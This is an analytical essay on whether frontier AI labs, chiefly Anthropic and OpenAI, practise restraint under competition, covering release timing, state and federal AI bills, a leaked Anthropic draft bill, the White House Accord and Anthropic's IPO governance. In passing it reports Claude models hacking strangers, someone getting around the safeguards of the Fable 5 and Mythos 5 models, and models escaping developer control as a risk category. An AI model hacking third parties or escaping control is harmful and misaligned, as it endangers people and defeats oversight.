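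OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but Altman had said three days before DeepSeek released R1 that o3-mini was about two weeks away. On February 2, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It published the safety report for deep research on February 25, more than three weeks after its highest-paying subscribers could use the agent. The safety report was clearly late, but this does not show that OpenAI skipped the tests, and nobody outside the company knows whether the report would have been ready on time if DeepSeek had not released R1.

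Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published its model card, a short summary of the model and its testing, about three weeks later. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its safety report on the same day, February 24. Amodei responded to DeepSeek with a public essay arguing that R1 was roughly what one would expect from falling costs. To slow the rival down, he called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic made no visible change to its own safeguards.

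In April, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers had six months for GPT-4, and some now had only days. This is the most worrying evidence from the period, but the reduction in testing time took place over two years, so DeepSeek cannot have caused most of it. OpenAI also added its rival clause in April. The clause does not name DeepSeek, though an open model with weak safeguards is an obvious example of what it covers.

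R1 was a limited test of what labs do when a rival moves ahead. DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the American companies at a low price, but it had not passed them, since OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model than o1.

### The "code red", December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI put more people to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and postponed advertising and agents for shopping and health. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

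This was closer to a real test of how a lab behaves when it is behind. The projects OpenAI postponed were commercial, and there is no public evidence that the company moved safety staff or dropped a safeguard. It also published a safety report with the new model. But The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for the release date.

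The most important unknown is how long the safety testers had, and how long they would have had without Gemini 3. If OpenAI published the start and end dates of its safety tests for every model, anyone could check whether testing gets shorter when a rival moves ahead. The release date alone cannot show this, since a company may release a model early because it finished training sooner, cut the tests, or had already planned to.

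### Who is ahead now

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week, until Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. The best Chinese open models are some months behind.

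These two models top the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and AI self-improvement, but judged it bad at software engineering. A lab can therefore pick a measure that puts it ahead or behind, depending on whether it wants influence or an excuse.

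Anthropic had been slightly behind before November. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. (Epoch AI's estimates can shift as new results come in, which may be why the same model later stood at 169.) Two points equal about seven weeks of progress. Anthropic led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, which probably matters more for automated AI research.

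In September Amodei had made only one commitment for Anthropic that held regardless of what others did, a commitment to let embedded evaluators work inside the company. His plan left limits on the speed of progress to a later step that depended on coordination with other companies, so the six-week training delay went beyond it. But Anthropic announced the delay three weeks after Fable 5.2 had put the company back in the lead. A sincere lab might slow down at that point because it had become more worried, but an ambitious lab might also do so because it was now ahead. The motive for OpenAI's August pause is similarly hard to infer. If OpenAI was behind at all, it was behind only in what it had made public, since it already had Astra, and GPT-6 Astra went on to lead the index.

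A rival's lead properly tests a lab's restraint when customers notice the lead and the lab has a finished model whose safeguards are not ready. OpenAI came close to the first condition in December 2025, but nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 was finished before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic could face a similar test within weeks. If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly stronger model before January and Amodei still extends the delay because the security work is unfinished, that will be much better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay.

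## How do they act when a law would bind them?

A law can make every company wait at once, so a company that blames competition for its speed should want one. Many AI leaders have called for regulation, but this is weak evidence until there is a rule that applies to their own company, costs it something and might pass. The price of an endorsement is roughly:

expected cost of support = Δp × c

Here c is what the rule would cost the lab, and Δp is how much the lab's support raises the chance that the rule becomes law. If a rule would cost the lab $200 million a year and its support raises the rule's chances from 40% to 45%, the lab gives up $10 million a year on average. If the rule has no chance of becoming law, Δp is zero and the lab gets publicity at no cost. If the rule hurts rivals more than it hurts the lab, c can be negative.

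It also matters whether a lab supports regulation in principle, supports a specific proposal, or asks for changes in private. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken their AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, but his 2023 testimony would have been a poor guide to how OpenAI responded to actual rules.

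### The state bills

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious test. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its changes would have dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and a rule that cloud companies identify their largest customers, and would have removed most of the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. If a catastrophe did occur, Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules in advance.

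Wiener accepted several of these changes, including dropping the agency and limiting the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. On August 21 Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The same day, OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill and arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google also opposed it. The bill passed both houses, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

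Anthropic's letter is mild evidence in the company's favour, because the bill would have bound it and was close to becoming law. But the power to sue before harm occurs is one of the most valuable parts of a law against catastrophes, since a fine afterwards may come too late to help anyone. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of that power, and then did not quite endorse the amended bill.

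Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant if they had joined federal testing or signed Europe's code of practice for AI. Google did not publicly endorse the bill.

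SB 53 itself required few changes from Anthropic, because the company already published most of what the law requires. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that supporting the bill was politically dangerous at the time, and that Anthropic argued for a stronger version but was "not the limiting factor". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic could support Amodei's account by publishing what it told legislators about the audit requirement.

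Once SB 53 became law, each company had to decide what to put in the framework that the state would hold it to. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to supplement its RSP. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the new document is weaker and has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic exposed less of its safety policy to legal enforcement than it could have, but this doesn't prove bad faith, because most corporate lawyers would have recommended the same thing.

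A company's later summary can make its record look better than it was, as New York's RAISE Act shows. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei lists the act with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But when the legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, his co-founder Jack Clark said that Anthropic had no official position and complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it did not apply to small companies. The legislature's version would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53 and signed it in December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

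| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | No public endorsement | Law |
| RAISE (2025) | Criticised the first text, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final text | No public endorsement | Law, after changes |

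Anthropic has the best record of the three companies on these bills. But it was most supportive of the weaker texts, and it had helped weaken SB 1047.

### Overruling the states

In March 2025 both OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to support *preemption* of state rules for frontier AI, meaning that federal law would override them. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* in June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He opposed the administration while the ban still had a real chance of passing, so his position is better evidence than an endorsement of a popular bill.

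In 2026, members of Congress again proposed preempting state AI laws, this time in exchange for federal safety requirements. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk and would override state laws on frontier AI.

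Companies and their executives have also spent money to influence AI legislation. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, while Google's parent company spent more than $10 million on all issues. Federal disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so these totals are little evidence of whether the companies supported safety laws.

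Election spending is easier to interpret. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation reveals less about OpenAI's policy than a company donation would. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. The gift was small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion that month, but it antagonized people with much more to spend.

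### The draft that leaked

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is unusually good evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. Readers can also compare it directly with what Amodei proposed in June and again in November.

| | June essay | Leaked October draft | November essay |
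|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom the lab may pay | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Who can block a model | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
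| What it can block | Release | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| State laws | The section on safety rules does not discuss them | Overrides several, and stops states from suspending models | Federal law is mainly a floor |

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that these thresholds mirror California's laws. However, California uses them to decide what companies must plan for and report, and the draft used them to limit when the government could step in.

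Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than FRONTIER in two main ways. It has no standards or licences for evaluators, so they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome audit. It also makes a dangerous model harder to block. The court would have to weigh the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

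Anthropic had a reason to fear a government with broad powers. Techdirt reported that in June the Trump administration placed export controls on the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone found a way around their safeguards, and that Anthropic shut off access to both. A company would naturally want a judge involved after this. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic had become more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

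Anthropic's description of its draft bill changed as criticism grew. A spokesperson first called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as language for discussion that did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

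Cimino also argued that a bill needs some preemption to pass because some members of Congress will not vote for any AI law that leaves states free to regulate AI themselves. This is true, but it doesn't explain the weak rules for evaluators, since a Republican and a Democrat had already backed stronger ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also rejects Cimino's comparison with urgent workplace hazards. Mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so he thinks the government should be able to take a model down before the dispute goes to court.

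The draft counts substantially against the restraint claim. Anthropic wrote it, it would have bound the company, and Congress was working on the subject. It was also weaker than what Amodei had publicly asked for four months earlier. The promise to revise it is much less informative, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have made the same promise after the leak.

### What Amodei proposed in November

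Amodei published his next proposals on November 30, four weeks after midterm elections in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
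- **Testing with power to block.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The government could stop a release, internal use or a training run if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors roughly the access its own employees have.
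- **A waiting period.** Every company would have to observe a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.
- **Capability limits.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last element, Amodei suggested two methods in September. The government could cap companies' computation for capabilities research, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh observes that the power to block training and the capability limits together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Anthropic's October draft had required an imminent danger before the government could block a model.

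Amodei also wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, and the dispute over the leaked draft was largely about how much. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability, so that a company that followed the AI law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they gave the government no role and proposed no waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI's leaders have therefore endorsed a principle close to Amodei's fifth element without supporting any law that would apply it.

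### Who would pay most

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for most of its rivals, since it already publishes risk reports and has let METR work inside the company. The power to block would give the government a new way to stop Anthropic's training, but a defined process would also protect the company from sudden orders like the one in June.

The more a lab's new models speed up its research, the more time the lab would lose to the waiting period. By the earlier formula for time lost, a 60-day wait sets a lab back 20 days if its new model makes research one and a half times as fast, but only about 5 days if the gain is 10 percent. Anthropic has told investors that it has reached its research-automation threshold, so it should expect to lose a lot of time. But it already waits voluntarily and loses time against rivals that do not, and a law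 would remove that disadvantage.

Capability limits would bind the leading labs first, and Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied for the lead. Google and others could catch up while those two waited for approval. But the version Amodei prefers lets a company go ahead once its safeguards are good enough, and he presumably expects Anthropic's to be among the first to qualify. A cap on computation would be harder to satisfy with better safeguards, and it would hurt a company that had just bought a lot of computing power. Calvin puts Anthropic's recent computing deals at $500 billion.

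The waiting period and the capability limits would therefore be the best tests of Anthropic's sincerity, since both could make it lose a lead. Neither has much chance of becoming federal law soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. In terms of the formula, c is large but Δp is currently close to zero. State legislatures could change this because they do not need the president's signature.

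### Is it self-serving?

Critics on opposite sides accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that the company was using fear to capture its regulators. Karpf, who wants much tougher rules than Sacks, wrote that the proposals in the September essay "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

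A rule can benefit a company and still be good for safety. If Anthropic tests its models carefully and a rival does not, a law that requires testing will help Anthropic and protect the public for the same reason. The accusation is more serious when a company leaves out the rules that would hurt it or makes them unusable. That fairly describes the blocking power in the October draft, but it fits the November proposals poorly.

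Calvin's October case against Anthropic had nine points, which Mowshowitz summarises in his account of the exchange. Four concern the AI race, such as the computing deals, the chip design team and the heavy spending on automated AI research. Two concern weaker written commitments: the February change to the RSP and the compliance framework. The last three are the leaked draft, the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and its letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in that letter rather than the model's goals, but later walked back the claim.

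Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business, defended the two policy changes, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then gave his own list of choices that had lost the company money or favour, including its work on SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, a clash with the Department of War and continued support for chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices hurt the company, but thinks that circumstances forced it to make several of them.

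Amodei's list is evidence for the restraint claim, since it shows that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses. Four of the items on Calvin's list support the acceleration objection. Calling them ordinary business does not answer that objection, because ordinary business can speed up the race too. Amodei and Calvin come closest to agreeing on the draft bill.

Amodei went further on December 7, in a reply to another critic. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Phoenix's technology desk, reports that he admitted the draft's preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill. He also promised that Anthropic would support the five elements in state and federal bills, and said this would soon be clear. The promise will be tested if a state bill with a 60-day wait or a power to block training gets close to passing,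 because Anthropic will have to endorse it, oppose it or ask for amendments. The amendments will be the most informative, but outsiders will see them only if the company or the legislators publish them.

### The White House Accord

Companies can also make promises in place of a law. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The layers include internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei says the Accord also advocates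 steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The first deadlines fall at the end of December.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The signatories left open the possibility of Congress later writing its terms into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that ignored the Accord would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. The president's anger may be a strong deterrent, given what happened to Fable 5, but it depends on one person's priorities, and Trump has said that he opposes any robust regulation.

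Signing the Accord is almost no evidence of a lab's motives. Meta and Nvidia, which are not safety-motivated labs, also signed, so a purely commercial company was about as likely to sign as a sincere one. The Accord is more useful as a baseline for judging later conduct. If Congress or a state takes up a law with similar terms, a signatory can hardly call those terms unworkable, so any objection would have to be about enforcement.

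## Can mission governance withstand public shareholders?

Anthropic signed the Accord as a private company. Seven weeks later its shares began trading on Nasdaq, so people who care only about growth can now own part of it. Anthropic has an unusually elaborate form of *mission governance*, meaning legal arrangements that hold a company to a purpose other than profit. Critics expect it to put profit first anyway. But public shareholders have almost no say in Anthropic's votes, so any pressure from them to speed up has to come through something other than voting.

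### What the directors may weigh

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

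Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to give up profit for safety but doesn't require it, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors can also release a model early on the theory that commercial success serves the mission. The law protects either decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve.

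*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Anthropic's main innovation as the addition of an outside body that elects directors.

### How the Trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

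Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot forbid the release. They can advise the four directors they elected, who can outvote the other three and delay the release or replace the chief executive. If those directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others. This could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it may be too slow when a release is days away.

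When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee in June, Anthropic described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is mostly indirect. The RSP does require the trustees to approve some risk reports, but Anthropic can rewrite that policy.

The Trust also has to fill its seats on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in early October that one of the four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The Trust was therefore not using its right to a majority, since it had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

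Besides Bernanke, the trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That is a weakness, because trustees who cannot judge a technical risk report have to rely on the company or find their own experts. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

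### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
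| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders needed a special share because they own so little of the company. Amodei has about 2 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic can issue any amount of new Class A stock without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

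Public investors decide general votes only when the founders are deadlocked or gone. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

### What the listing changed

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, elected one. The founders' votes now decide all three seats. Their extra votes are new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that these were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Going public therefore reduced investors' formal control over Anthropic.

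The listing also clarified who can overrule the Trust. In the earlier charter, loops had found no way for shareholders to do so, because converting the Class T share required the Trust's consent. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. The prospectus came out four days later, and Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

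Requiring the employees' agreement is a safeguard only if they would side with the Trust. Many of them joined because they care about safety, and some would probably resist an attempt to take away the Trust's power. They also own shares that would lose value if the trustees stopped a profitable model. In a crisis, they would have to choose between the founders they work for and a few trustees most of them have never met.

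Anthropic has planned for the founders' departure too. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover. While the share exists, the company can use Nasdaq's exemptions for "controlled companies", and it has used one to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

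The founders' control is weak evidence about their motives. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. A founder who cared only about money would want that control too. An arrangement like the Trust is much rarer and therefore better evidence of good intentions, though it would be stronger evidence if the Trust had ever overruled the founders in public.

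### Who could sue if Anthropic slowed down

A shareholder who thought the directors had ignored profit could sue them for failing to balance the three interests. In a listed PBC, Delaware law allows such a suit only from shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, and a pension fund could easily own that many. But the fund would probably lose. It would have to show that the directors were careless or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the delay, and the directors could point to a purpose stated on the first page of the prospectus.

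The same rule lets a large shareholder sue if the company neglects its mission. People outside the company cannot sue on that ground, even if its models endanger them, because mentioning the public in a PBC's charter does not by itself give directors a legal duty to the public.

Claims about disclosure are more dangerous. Buyers in an offering can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact, whatever the company's purpose. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after the listing. If its leaders had decided on the delay by November 19, a buyer could argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. No public evidence shows that they had. Buyers who paid $83 and held their shares also had a profit by December, so they would have little to claim.

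Suppliers impose the strictest legal constraint. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power, and a supplier can claim payment under them without proving that the directors balanced competing interests badly.

### The money

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The share price rose 17 percent that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares in total, so buyers in the offering got about a twentieth of the company.

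Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about 47 percent more than in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash before the offering at $131 billion, so it could cover losses of that size for a long time.

The commitments are far larger. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Future commitments totaled about $895 billion, according to the amended prospectus. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so paying that much would take about 13 years of revenue. If the bills fell evenly over ten years, they would average about $90 billion a year, and revenue has to cover all other expenses as well.

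These contracts make it much harder for Anthropic to slow down. A company that rents computing power by the month can stop training and save money, but Anthropic has promised to pay for capacity that makes sense only if the company keeps growing. It can use the chips for safety research or to serve customers, but safety research doesn't bring in revenue to pay the suppliers.

According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Lichtenberg does find that it warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Still, they bought shares in a company that expects to profit from recursive self-improvement,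 which its chief executive wants to restrain.

The six-week delay is modest evidence that the leaders will disappoint those investors when they think safety requires it.

### What a six-week delay might cost

Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $1.3 billion a week, but a delay does not stop those sales, because customers can still use the current models. It postpones the extra sales that the next model would bring. If the rest of the schedule also moves by six weeks and no customer leaves for good:

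lost revenue = (6/13) × R × u

Here R is quarterly revenue, 6/13 is the six-week delay as a fraction of a 13-week quarter, and u is the proportion by which the new model would raise revenue. Nobody outside Anthropic knows u. A value of 50 percent is a high guess, since it slightly exceeds the company's growth in the whole third quarter. Sales may also be much higher by the time a model trained in 2027 is ready.

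| Extra revenue from the new model | Lost at $17 billion a quarter | Lost if quarterly revenue has doubled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 25% | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | $7.8 billion |

Even the lowest figure is more than the third-quarter operating loss. Much of the lost revenue would also be lost profit, because Anthropic has to pay for its computing power either way.

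Permanently losing customers could cost more. If the delay drove away customers who account for 2 percent of revenue, Anthropic would lose $340 million every quarter, or $3.4 billion over ten quarters. If rivals were delayed too, it might lose almost no customers. On these assumptions, the delay would be a real sacrifice for most companies, but the largest figure in the table is less than half a percent of Anthropic's market value.

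### What the share price shows

The shares fell below $83 in the week after the offering. On November 30, when Amodei announced the delay, they rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). They ended the day up 15.9 percent.

One day's price is very weak evidence that investors reward caution. The gain added about $260 billion to Anthropic's value, more than thirty times the largest estimate in the table, so traders were clearly reacting to more than lost sales. Some may have decided that a company able to accept a delay must be well ahead. Others may have been relieved that the delay wasn't longer. Amodei also made other announcements at the same time, including that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and general market news moves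 shares too.

Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the return they would have expected without it:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Event studies estimate a stock's expected return from how it usually moves with the market, normally over a hundred days or more. November 30 was only the seventh day of public trading in Anthropic's shares. The price had already risen 17 percent in one day and lost that gain within a week, so a large move was not unusual.

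A better test would be how investors react when a delay visibly hurts revenue. If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months, reported falling revenue, and still kept most of its market value, that would be good evidence that its shareholders are patient. A sharp fall in its value would not settle whether mission governance can withstand public shareholders, because the founders could continue the delay anyway.

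Reuters saw investor pressure in the gap between Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period and the longer one Amodei recommends for everyone. Investors may have influenced the choice, but a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so Anthropic would have had a reason to choose a shorter wait even without outside shareholders.

### OpenAI's route

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no owners, but its founders soon realised that donations would not pay for enough computing power. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that could take investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

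OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the CEO, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal power to do so, and neither investors nor employees had a vote. But almost all the employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

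OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, reversed within days, is the strongest evidence that mission governance can fail without anyone breaking the rules. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot make staff stay or investors keep paying. The case is less conclusive about safety, because an independent review found that the board had acted over a breakdown in trust rather than a safety concern. The directors also explained themselves poorly. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them a dangerous model.

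In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 it completed a *recapitalization*, a reorganisation of who owns what. This made the business a PBC and removed the limits on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the business and kept the power to appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

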